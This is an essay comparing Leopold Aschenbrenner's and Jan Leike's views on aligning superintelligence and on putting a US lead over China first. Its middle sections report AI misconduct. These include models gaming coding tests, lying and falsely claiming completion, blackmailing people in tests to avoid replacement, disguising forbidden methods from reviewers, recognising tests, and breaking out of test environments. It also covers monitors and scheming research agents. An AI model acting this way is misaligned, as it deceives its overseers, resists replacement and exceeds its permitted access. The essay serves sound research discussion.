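# Aschenbrenner and Leike on Superalignment: Whether China or Misalignment Should Come First

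## The two researchers, their team and the problem they worked on

The researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Jan Leike worked on the same team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI asked the team, called Superalignment, to find out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Leike co-led the team, and Aschenbrenner was one of its researchers. Both men think the problem can be solved with enough effort. Both left OpenAI in the spring of 2024. Within weeks, Aschenbrenner wrote publicly that the United States must keep its lead over China in AI, while Leike wrote that AI companies must put safety ahead of products.

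### Alignment and the limits of human ratings

Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend, including keeping to basic limits such as not lying. A misaligned system pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developers did not intend and would reject. In *Superalignment*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner treats the question of whose values an AI should hold as a separate problem. Developers need a technique that reliably instils whatever behaviour they choose, even something as basic as obeying the law, and he thought nobody had one for very powerful systems.

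Developers had a technique that worked well for the systems of 2023 and 2024, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a base model, which has learned to predict text and contains a great deal of knowledge. Aschenbrenner says it mostly answers with a garble resembling random web pages. The model generates answers to many requests, people rate each answer as good or bad, and further training makes well-rated behaviour more likely and badly rated behaviour less likely. After enough training, the model follows instructions and refuses some requests, such as those for help with a bioweapon. Aschenbrenner credits much of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

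The procedure depends on the rater being able to tell good from bad. Aschenbrenner imagines a superhuman system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A human rater asked whether the code contains a security backdoor, a hidden way in for an intruder, could not say. Without a meaningful rating, training cannot reinforce good behaviour or penalise bad behaviour. Guessing is worse, because training then rewards code that looks harmless to someone who cannot read it.

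A mild version of this problem already existed when he wrote. AI companies were paying professional software engineers to rate ChatGPT's code, and raters' pay had risen from a few dollars an hour to about $100 an hour for the hardest science questions. Paying more gets a company better raters, but only up to the level of the best human experts.

Aschenbrenner uses a simplified case to explain why a missing rating would be dangerous. An AI system learns by trial and error, over long stretches of work, to run a business and make money. Lying, fraud and hacking can all make money, so this training may well strengthen those behaviors. Developers would want to add side constraints (don't lie, don't break the law), but with RLHF they can do so only where people notice the violation. He writes that things may turn out benign by default, but nobody knows, and the stakes are too high to rely on luck.

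OpenAI gave the same diagnosis a year earlier when it announced the team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It said that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than they are, so methods that rely on human supervision will not scale. A footnote adds that models have so far tended to carry good behaviour over from training into use, but that this could change. Models could also become able to detect and undermine supervision during training.

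The announcement concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Superalignment is the alignment of AI systems much more capable than the people who supervise them. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. It focused on superintelligence rather than the nearer prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, because it was unsure how fast the technology would advance and preferred to prepare for the harder case.

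The speed matters because of what researchers call an intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that follows when AI systems do AI research. Aschenbrenner thinks this could turn roughly human-level systems into vastly superhuman ones in less than a year. Developers would then have months to move from systems that RLHF can handle to systems that it can't, and the first serious failure might already be a catastrophe. At the slower pace of ordinary research, they could find out where their methods fail while the failures still did little harm.

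Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. A lead is the time by which one country's or company's best AI is ahead of a rival's, so the theft of a model's weights can erase a lead in a day. In his chapter on alignment, Aschenbrenner imagines developers who have just patched some bad behaviour in a test without really understanding why the patch worked, and who then learn that China has stolen the weights and begun its own intelligence explosion. *Situational Awareness* thus treats the race with China and the alignment problem as parts of one emergency, which makes it harder to tell how he ranks them.

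### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and its chief scientist, and Leike, then OpenAI's Head of Alignment. They set themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The company promised the team 20% of the computing power ("compute") it had secured by then, but Fortune (2024) reported that it never kept that promise.

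The team did not plan to align a superintelligence by hand. It wanted first to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system able to do alignment research about as well as human experts, and trustworthy enough to be given the work. With a great deal of compute, such a system could then take on the harder problem of aligning its more capable successors. OpenAI described three steps towards the first one:

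1. Develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge. AI systems would help people evaluate the work of other AI systems, which the field calls scalable oversight. The team would also study generalization, here meaning how a model behaves on tasks nobody can supervise after it has learned from tasks that somebody can.
2. Check the result, with automated searches both for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
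3. Test the checks themselves, by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the methods catch them.

OpenAI also said that to succeed, the team would have to produce evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved. This standard is demanding because a system could behave well in every test and still not meet it if outsiders lacked good reason to trust the tests. The announcement called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and acknowledged that the team might fail.

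Much of this continued Leike's existing work on a larger scale. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), the alignment team he already led had worked on training with human feedback, on AI systems that assist human evaluators, and on AI systems that do alignment research. The new team focused mainly on the last of these, and most of the old team joined it.

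Leike was much more senior in the team than Aschenbrenner. He had a doctorate in machine learning from the Australian National University, had worked at the AI company DeepMind, and had been at OpenAI since 2021. He and Sutskever signed the announcement as its authors, with Aschenbrenner listed below them as a contributor. Aschenbrenner had graduated from Columbia University in 2021 in economics and mathematics-statistics. He then worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charity that gave grants for research on humanity's long-term prospects, until its parent company, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed in November 2022. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and stayed for about a year.

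He still did real technical work there. In December 2023 he, Leike, Sutskever and nine others published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which the team used a small model to supervise a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. So the later disagreement did not arise because one of them misunderstood the problem. Their difference in seniority probably did affect what each could see. Leike ran a programme that depended on the company's promises of compute, and he dealt with its leadership about priorities, while Aschenbrenner saw the company as a researcher.

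### What happened to them after the spring of 2024

The team lasted ten months. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, officially for leaking internal information, a reason he disputes (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*). In mid-May Sutskever announced he was leaving. Leike resigned the same week and gave his reasons publicly on Friday 17 May (CBS News, *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*). His main charge was that safety had come second to products (quoted in Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into the company's other research.

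By 28 May Leike had joined Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees. According to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*, he said he would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research there. This was more or less the Superalignment plan.

Aschenbrenner published the 165-page *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* online, on his own, in June. AI researchers normally use "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, but he meant that governments and investors should grasp how soon AGI might come and what the United States stood to lose by falling behind. The essay reached well beyond the field, to technology founders, policymakers and national security officials. Opinion within the field was divided. One specialist in AI governance told Goldman that Aschenbrenner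 had packaged very well what was already common wisdom inside the leading companies, while a former OpenAI researcher said that some people worried about existential risk thought he had sold out.

The second complaint was about money. In 2024 Aschenbrenner also started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, which invests in companies likely to gain from AI, such as chipmakers and electricity suppliers. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The German investor site aktiencheck.de, in *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*, puts the fund at about $225 million at the end of 2024, with returns of 193% in 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026. By early July 2026 it stood at around $45 billion, including borrowed money and private holdings.

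Borrowing nearly destroyed the fund. It held roughly four dollars of shares for every dollar of capital. When AI-related stocks fell sharply in July, its lenders demanded more collateral, and Aschenbrenner had to sell nearly all his publicly traded shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. The fund lost 67% that month. About $10 billion remained, most of it in private companies, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*. Earlier gains were large enough to keep the fund up for the year. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* illustrates this with £100, which a 439% gain turned into £539 and a 65% loss in the third quarter then reduced to about £189. That is close to the 88.5% gain the fund reported for January to September.

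The July losses do not refute the essay. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* points out that the building of chips, data centres and power supply he had predicted was going ahead, and some of the shares recovered right after he sold them. Nor can share prices test a claim about China. But the fund gives Aschenbrenner a large financial interest in AI growing fast, and one of his biggest holdings is Anthropic, where Leike works. A reader may reasonably keep that in mind when weighing Aschenbrenner's later statements, though this does not make them false.

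As of December 2026 Aschenbrenner still runs the fund. A regulatory filing of 16 November shows that he had bought publicly traded AI stocks again by the end of September, and he told investors that he had paid off all the loans. His expectations for AI remain high, and in a letter of 24 November he wrote that AI is beginning to improve itself. He expects "a civilization of alien geniuses" in 2028 unless someone bans AI, according to am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*, a Hong Kong report that relays the Wall Street Journal.

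Leike's present position is less well documented, because he has kept to research and made less news. He holds a senior post on alignment at Anthropic. In January 2026 The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reported that Andrea Vallone, who had founded a research team at OpenAI, was moving to Anthropic and would work under him. His exact title is uncertain. In September, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) described Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger as alignment science lead.

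Other people call the two positions "China-first" and "misalignment-first". These labels make it sound as if the two men were answering the same question, but Aschenbrenner was writing about national strategy and Leike was explaining why he had left a company. Both worked on the same technical problem and think it solvable, so why do they disagree about what should come first? Do they differ on how bad authoritarian control would be, on whether an American lead would give researchers more time to work on alignment, or on how far to trust governments and companies?

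## What they agree on: superhuman AI can be aligned, with effort

Aschenbrenner and Leike both say that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, and both expect researchers to learn how by much the same route. Aschenbrenner calls this route the "default plan" in *Situational Awareness* and expects the field to muddle through. Leike gave his current version in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable". Their different priorities therefore can't be explained by Aschenbrenner thinking alignment is easy and Leike thinking it is hard.

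### The plan, step by step

Both men have kept the Superalignment team's idea of leaving the hardest alignment work to an automated researcher. Aschenbrenner thinks people could never manage that work directly, while Leike thinks it might be extremely difficult and that they don't have to try. The plan goes like this:

1. Align a system that is about as good as people at AI research, or slightly better, with improved versions of today's methods.
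2. Collect evidence that the system can be trusted.
3. Set many copies of it to work on alignment research, with people directing and checking them.
4. Use what they find to align a more capable system, collect new evidence about that one, and let it take over more of the research. Then repeat.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the same chain in general terms. People and copies of the current system, Agent N, together estimate the probability that its successor, Agent N+1, is secretly pursuing aims of its own. If that probability is low enough, developers put Agent N+1 to work, and it helps estimate the same probability for Agent N+2. The chain works if each system is only a little more capable than the one before, so that the older system can do the research needed to align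 the newer one. It also needs a trustworthy first system, Agent 0, since a misaligned one could sabotage all the later research.

The two men picture Agent 0 a little differently. Leike wants a model that is as good as his own team at alignment research and that the team trusts more than itself. He expects people to be able to read and understand its work, because alignment research is their own field. Aschenbrenner expects it to be partly beyond them already, because AI abilities are uneven. By the time a system matches a human researcher at the researcher's weakest skill, it will be far ahead at others. He compares supervising it to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate. He considers this easier than supervising a true superintelligence, which he compares to a first grader supervising someone with a doctorate.

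Aschenbrenner also wants safeguards in case the alignment methods fail. He wants developers to keep powerful systems on computers with no outside connection, use trusted AI systems to monitor less trusted ones, leave biology and chemistry out of the training data, and put off the riskiest kinds of training for as long as possible. He thinks a true superintelligence could get around almost all such safeguards, but they are meant to make early mistakes survivable.

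### Supervising a system that is slightly ahead

Aschenbrenner hopes several lines of research will show how to carry out the first step, when the system is already somewhat better than its raters. Leike has worked on the same ones.

The simplest approach is to have people judge the system's work, since judging work is usually easier than producing it. A research paper can take months to write, but another expert can judge it in a couple of hours (though catching fraud might take longer). Experts with plenty of time could therefore reject a good deal of bad behaviour by a system somewhat smarter than they are. This advantage shrinks as the system gets further ahead of them. Aschenbrenner points out that OpenAI's older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably have caught GPT-4 misbehaving, even though judging is the easier job.

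Scalable oversight gives raters AI help so that they can evaluate more than they could alone. For example, a second model trained to criticise code might flag line 394,894 of a million-line program as suspicious, and a person can then check that line. Other proposals have two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, or break a hard question into easier ones. Leike co-authored one such scheme, recursive reward modelling, in 2018. Aschenbrenner expects these methods to help a lot when there is too much for people to check, as with the million lines of code. He is less hopeful when the system has ideas that its supervisors lack. His example is a model that invents quantum physics while the people checking it know only Newtonian physics.

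For those cases he relies on generalisation, and there is some reason to expect good behaviour to carry over from problems people can judge to problems they can't. Models trained with English-language ratings also tend to behave well in French and Spanish, though nobody rated them in those languages. Aschenbrenner adds that a superhuman model that breaks the law should already know that it is doing so, since illegality is a natural concept that the model would have. Its supervisors would then only need to draw out that knowledge, and even much less capable supervisors might manage it.

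### The experiment they published together

Leike and Aschenbrenner, with ten colleagues, tested this last idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) by having a small model supervise a larger one. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken roughly ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

For each task, they first trained the small model on correct answers and had it answer new questions. They then trained the large model on the small model's answers, including the mistakes. They also trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. The large model might have just learned to copy the small model's mistakes, but they hoped it had already learned enough about the task from its earlier training for flawed answers to show it what people wanted.

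They measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the small model and the perfectly supervised large model that the large model covers with weak supervision:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong performance} - \text{weak performance}}{\text{strong ceiling performance} - \text{weak performance}}$$

Suppose the small model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the large model answers 80% correctly after perfect supervision but 75% after learning from the small model. The PGR is then (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75. A score of 0 means that the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have with perfect supervision.

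| Task | Plain training on the small model's answers | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks (ethics, common sense, sentiment and others) | PGR above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80% |
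| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Going through two models of intermediate size, which helped most with the largest students |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the large model on the conversations without the ratings, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The large models nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On the language tasks, a GPT-4 model with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 performed close to GPT-3.5. The results were weakest on reward modeling, the task that matters most for alignment. In RLHF, developers first train a "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman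 systems.

Using a small model to train a medium one, and the medium one to train a large one, is a small-scale version of the shared plan, in which each AI generation aligns the next. This worked well for chess, where one big step had failed. In preliminary tests, it gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on preference prediction.

The paper came with serious caveats. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so human mistakes could be much easier for it to imitate than GPT-2's were for GPT-4. The large models had also been trained on a great deal of human text, much of it at the level the test demanded, whereas a superhuman model will have no superhuman text to train on. Both differences could make the results look too good. None of the methods worked on every task, and Burns and colleagues recommended none of them for practical use, but they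 had shown that researchers could start measuring progress on the problem. *Weak-to-strong generalization*, OpenAI's announcement of the results, also offered $10 million in grants to encourage others to work on it.

Later work has mostly confirmed this mixed picture. EleutherAI, a research group, tested a range of possible improvements, and only a version of the confidence reward showed possible signs of helping consistently. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mainly theoretical study, traces the limits of the approach to the quality of the weak supervisor and to the training objective. The weak model must generalise well, and its confidence must match its accuracy. Too much training on its answers makes the strong model copy its errors. If the same holds for people supervising AI, better human judgement will remain necessary however capable the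 AI becomes.

### How fast the change would come

Aschenbrenner says he is "incredibly bullish" on solving the technical problem. He thinks many easy gains remain because, by his count, only a few dozen people were working seriously on it in 2024. He also thinks the field has been lucky. Models often learn what their trainers meant, rather than the strange substitute some researchers had expected, and the first human-level systems may well reason in written English, which people can read. He gives the default plan "a pretty reasonable shot" of working on somewhat superhuman systems.

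Aschenbrenner fears the next stage, the jump to vastly superhuman systems in less than a year. In his account, 100 million automated researchers would by then have made a decade's worth of AI progress. The resulting systems could have a different design and reason in an internal form that nobody can read, so evidence that a method worked on earlier systems might be of little use. He also doubts that automated alignment research would keep up with automated capabilities research, where progress is easier to measure.

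Leike's optimism in 2026 rests on a year of large-scale reinforcement learning that had not yet happened when Aschenbrenner wrote. Aschenbrenner had advised developers to avoid training models by trial and error on long tasks for as long as they could, because it might reward lying and power-seeking. During 2025 the companies greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning anyway. At first the results looked bad. Leike recalls that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed its coding tests, that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and that most of the early models trained this way would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid replacement. He was nervous enough to write an internal memo, which he now says aged badly.

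He changed his mind mainly because of automated audits, in which one AI system is given a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A third system reads the exchange and scores it. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved over that period. Simple remedies often worked. For example, Anthropic's researchers made training examples that targeted the kind of behaviour seen in the blackmail tests, and the rate of that behaviour fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

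The models may have looked better aligned because they had learned to recognise tests. Anthropic found some test-awareness, and traced much of it in Opus 4.5 to one set of training data. After the researchers removed that data, the model was both less aware of being tested and less misaligned, so Leike thinks test-awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. However, he can vouch only for Anthropic's models, and he calls the audits, which his company ran on its own products, very imperfect.

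Leike says this progress came "on easy mode", because people can still read what present models write and check whether it is right. When they no longer can, many current methods will no longer work as they do now. He calls this the hard problem of alignment, and it is still unsolved. His team spent much of 2025 trying to apply scalable oversight to what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where no clear test separates a good answer from a bad one, and made little progress. He isn't sure why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which researchers have reliable answers don't benefit from careful reasoning, so better reasoning gives the methods no advantage.

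Still, Leike thinks the automated alignment researcher is close. By the end of 2025, Claude was writing nearly all of his team's research code, running standard experiments with little help, and doing most of the reading of test transcripts. It could also pass the brainstorming part of the team's job interview. In an informal poll around the release of Opus 4.5, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Leike expects the remaining progress to come in small steps, which would let researchers adjust their safeguards with each new model.

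Other researchers have also grown more hopeful. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, which is a stronger claim than Leike makes.

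Leike describes the transition from today's models to the automated researcher as "continuous," but he does not reject the intelligence explosion. Later in the same essay he writes that AI has begun to improve itself, that capabilities might soon advance much faster, and that there may not be much time to work out how to align a superintelligence. Aschenbrenner has very similar worries. Leike is calmer about the approach to human-level systems and says less about what comes after.

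### Could researchers trust what the AI finds?

The most detailed criticism of the shared plan in 2026 comes from Bowkis and colleagues. They argue that even if the AIs doing the research are not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing hidden aims, they could still convince people that a dangerous system is safe.

Researchers can't directly measure whether a powerful model would do something catastrophic without giving it the chance. They have to rely on indirect evidence from honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and readings of a model's internals. They then have to judge how well each result applies to the real system and what the results show together. Human judgement is often wrong on fuzzy tasks like these. Training an AI on human ratings of such work teaches it to produce research that people find convincing, and the remaining errors will be those that reviewers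 tend to miss.

Some of the errors may also be ones a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Bowkis and colleagues describe an AI that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI systems also produce far more work than people have time to check. Even now, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These lapses are fairly easy to catch, but the worry is that later ones won't be.

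Even if every result is correct, AI-written papers can also overstate a model's safety when taken together, because they may rely on the same mistaken theory. Suppose, for illustration, that ten papers each double the odds that a new model is safe. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would raise them to 1,024 to 1. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the probability that the model is unsafe is about 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 1,000. Copies of one model are especially likely to make the same mistakes because they share the same training and blind spots.

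Science usually corrects such errors over time. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a medium thought to carry light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment, researchers might not discover the error until they release the dangerous system. The methods Leike and Aschenbrenner favour don't readily solve this problem either. Researchers can't confirm that good judgement has generalised from easy questions to hard ones unless they can check the answers to the hard ones. Debate and similar schemes break a large question into parts, but have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are linked.

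Leike partly answers this in his essay. He thinks an automated researcher can do a great deal without mastering fuzzy tasks, because people have made much of the field measurable. He cites PGR and the audits as examples. Where the AI lacks research taste, he would let it try many ideas, keep the promising ones and have it replicate the most interesting results many times. This seems a good answer to the lack of taste, but it works less well against shared errors, since a model that repeats its own experiment may repeat the mistake. Leike knows the objection well. Bowkis and colleagues thank him and his colleague Evan Hubinger for reviewing their paper, though that doesn't mean either endorsed it.

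*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) shows how far the measurable part can go. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, who was also an author of the 2023 experiment, built automated alignment researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on small open models and sharing their results. Each method was scored with a measure related to PGR, the share of the distance from the untrained model to a perfect result that the method covered. The score combined several tests, and a method that made no progress on any one of them scored zero overall.

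The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the AI researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, mostly without harming general ability. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the AI researchers found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. The people had only one attempt each and could not revise it, while the AI's result was the best of about 150, so the AI had more chances to get lucky. The AI researchers were still far cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a human.

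In a smaller trial, they came closer to the handover that the plan depends on. They had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early, only partly trained version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours of Sonnet 5's work, the model scored 65% in automated audits. The version that Anthropic released, after full alignment training, scores 72%. This is encouraging, but the two models were very close in capability, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

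Monitoring also caught the AI researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, they re-ran the same model to get a lucky score, but in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their AI researchers were not trying hard to hide it.

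Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' paper but neither refute it nor claim to. They chose tasks where a fixed test, rather than someone's opinion, determines whether a method works, so their study doesn't cover failures that nobody has a test for. They also expect the hardest failures to appear only over days of independent work. Because each experiment would then be slow, they think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, a possibility Aschenbrenner raised two years earlier.

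### "No plan" for superintelligence

Hubinger's view is harder to classify. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current models pretty well aligned and says that handing research over to AI is "a very good plan", though he has also said that there is no plan. He argues that the good news comes from the easier problems. People can still check what models do, and the misaligned models found so far were bad at hiding their misalignment, often writing out their intentions.

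Hubinger worries most about training AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, where success involves gaining money and influence. Aschenbrenner used almost the same example. In early 2024, Hubinger estimated a 20 to 25% chance that such training would prove catastrophic. Nearly two years later, he thought developers had done too little of it to learn much either way, which limits what Leike can conclude from the 2025 results.

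He also doesn't think people can leave the hard parts to the AI. Aligning the automated researcher might require solving some of those hard parts first. Human researchers who have never worked on them would not know what to ask the AI or how to judge its answers. And in a race there might not be enough time to do everything at the end.

In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, Hubinger wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it (quoted in Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*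 that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, agreed that researchers have no reliable method, only ones that "can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Marks also pointed to recent cases in which models from several developers had broken out of test environments and into real companies without being asked to, which happened despite the low audit scores of 2025.

Leike agrees with Hubinger on the state of the science, since he too calls the alignment of superintelligence unsolved. Hubinger probably means something stricter by a plan. Nolan notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both hope more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. That is a plan for finding a solution, but it doesn't include the solution or a way to recognise it. Leike thinks a human-level automated researcher can find the solution if people could have found it. Hubinger, who works on the same problem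 at the same company, is much less sure that the work will be done in time.

### How close the two views are

Aschenbrenner and Leike agree more about how hard alignment is than Leike and Hubinger do. Both think researchers can align roughly human-level systems with foreseeable methods, and that those systems can then do most of the remaining alignment work. Both admit that people don't know how to supervise what they can't understand. Both now say AI has started to improve itself, Leike in his January essay and Aschenbrenner in his November letter to investors.

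They disagree about how much of the difficulty comes early. Aschenbrenner expects the first automated researchers to be partly unreadable and the jump in capability after them to be very fast, while Leike expects people to understand the first ones well enough. Some of this disagreement comes from timing, since Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024, before the setbacks and improvements of 2025. His fears about the later jump remain untested because nobody has built systems that advanced yet.

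Their limited disagreement about alignment can't explain their priorities, because Aschenbrenner gives a more frightening account of it than Leike does, yet puts the lead over China first. Leike resigned over safety, but he says he had been optimistic about the technical problem since at least 2022, two years before he left OpenAI.

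## Aschenbrenner's case for putting the US lead over China first

Aschenbrenner briefly ranks the dangers of AI in the alignment chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he writes that misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". In a footnote, he says he worries most about things becoming "totally crazy" around superintelligence, and gives new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and unknown unknowns as examples. He adds authoritarian rule, which he thinks people should not underrate given the lessons of history, and says superintelligence might let authoritarians dominate "for billions of years".

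Neither passage mentions China or gives a probability, so "China-first" is a poor description of how Aschenbrenner ranks dangers. It is a fair description of what he wants done, since in the next chapter of *Situational Awareness*, "The Free World Must Prevail", he calls a healthy lead for an alliance of democracies "the main—perhaps the only—hope".

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead would reduce every danger on his list. One is new weapons, which he calls the greatest existential risk from AGI "on the historical view". Destruction has become cheaper throughout history, and he expects superintelligence to speed this up, perhaps with diseases that spread silently before they kill, or mosquito-sized drones carrying poison. North Korea has a bioweapons programme, but US agencies judge that its ability to genetically engineer organisms is limited. Stolen superintelligence could remove that limit. He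 thinks only a country far ahead of the rest could make the others accept rules against such weapons.

Aschenbrenner thinks war is more likely when two rivals are close and each new invention upsets the balance between them. A democratic lead would also keep dictators from reaching superintelligence first. To reduce the risk of misalignment, a country well ahead could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion or move much of its computing power to alignment research, though it might not choose to. He had also argued publicly against an AI pause, which fits this view because the US would lose its lead if it paused and China did not.

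Others still make a version of this case. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues advised the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time to manage risks and leverage in negotiations.

### The argument

Aschenbrenner's chapter runs to many pages, but the argument has five steps:

1. The first country to have superintelligence gains decisive military power over the others.
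2. China can compete for it, by building more than the United States and by stealing algorithms or model weights.
3. A dictator with loyal machines could stay in power permanently.
4. A treaty would not hold, because any country could break it quickly and gain enormously by doing so.
5. Democracies must therefore lead. They have to secure their AI companies against theft, and offer China a deal once they are clearly winning.

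Someone who puts misalignment first could accept several of Aschenbrenner's claims. His claims about nuclear weapons and China's route to superintelligence are more particular to him, and much of his urgency depends on them.

### From a lead in AI to a lead in weapons

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead can decide a war is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. An attacker would normally want three to five times as many troops as a dug-in defender. The US-led coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits the coalition's guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, which he describes as a lead of 20 to 30 years.

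He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, or at least ten years of progress per year. At that rate, a country two or three years ahead in AI would have weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced, the same gap as in the Gulf War. The comparison depends on that rate. If military technology advanced three times as fast as usual rather than ten, the same lead would amount to six to nine years, a real advantage but not a hopeless mismatch.

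The coalition had also already built its weapons and trained people to use them. A superintelligence might quickly design a better missile, but somebody would still have to manufacture thousands of them. Aschenbrenner answers that automated labour would bring an industrial explosion, with economic growth in the tens of percent a year and robot factories producing billions of drones. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction there will be. Sophy Yan, an investor quoted in Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*, raised the manufacturing problem in response to his more recent forecasts: "You cannot prompt-engineer an industrial supply chain into existence."

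Aschenbrenner thinks some attacks would need little manufacturing, so a lead of only months might be enough. He mentions hacking that shuts down an enemy's armed forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and bioweapons. Hacking seems the most plausible, because a country that has the software can copy it immediately. But the defender's AI would be only somewhat less advanced, and the defender could use it to repair its own systems.

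In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need much more scrutiny. If AGI came ten years later, there would be less reason to hurry, but Aschenbrenner's argument about the value of a lead would not change.

### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

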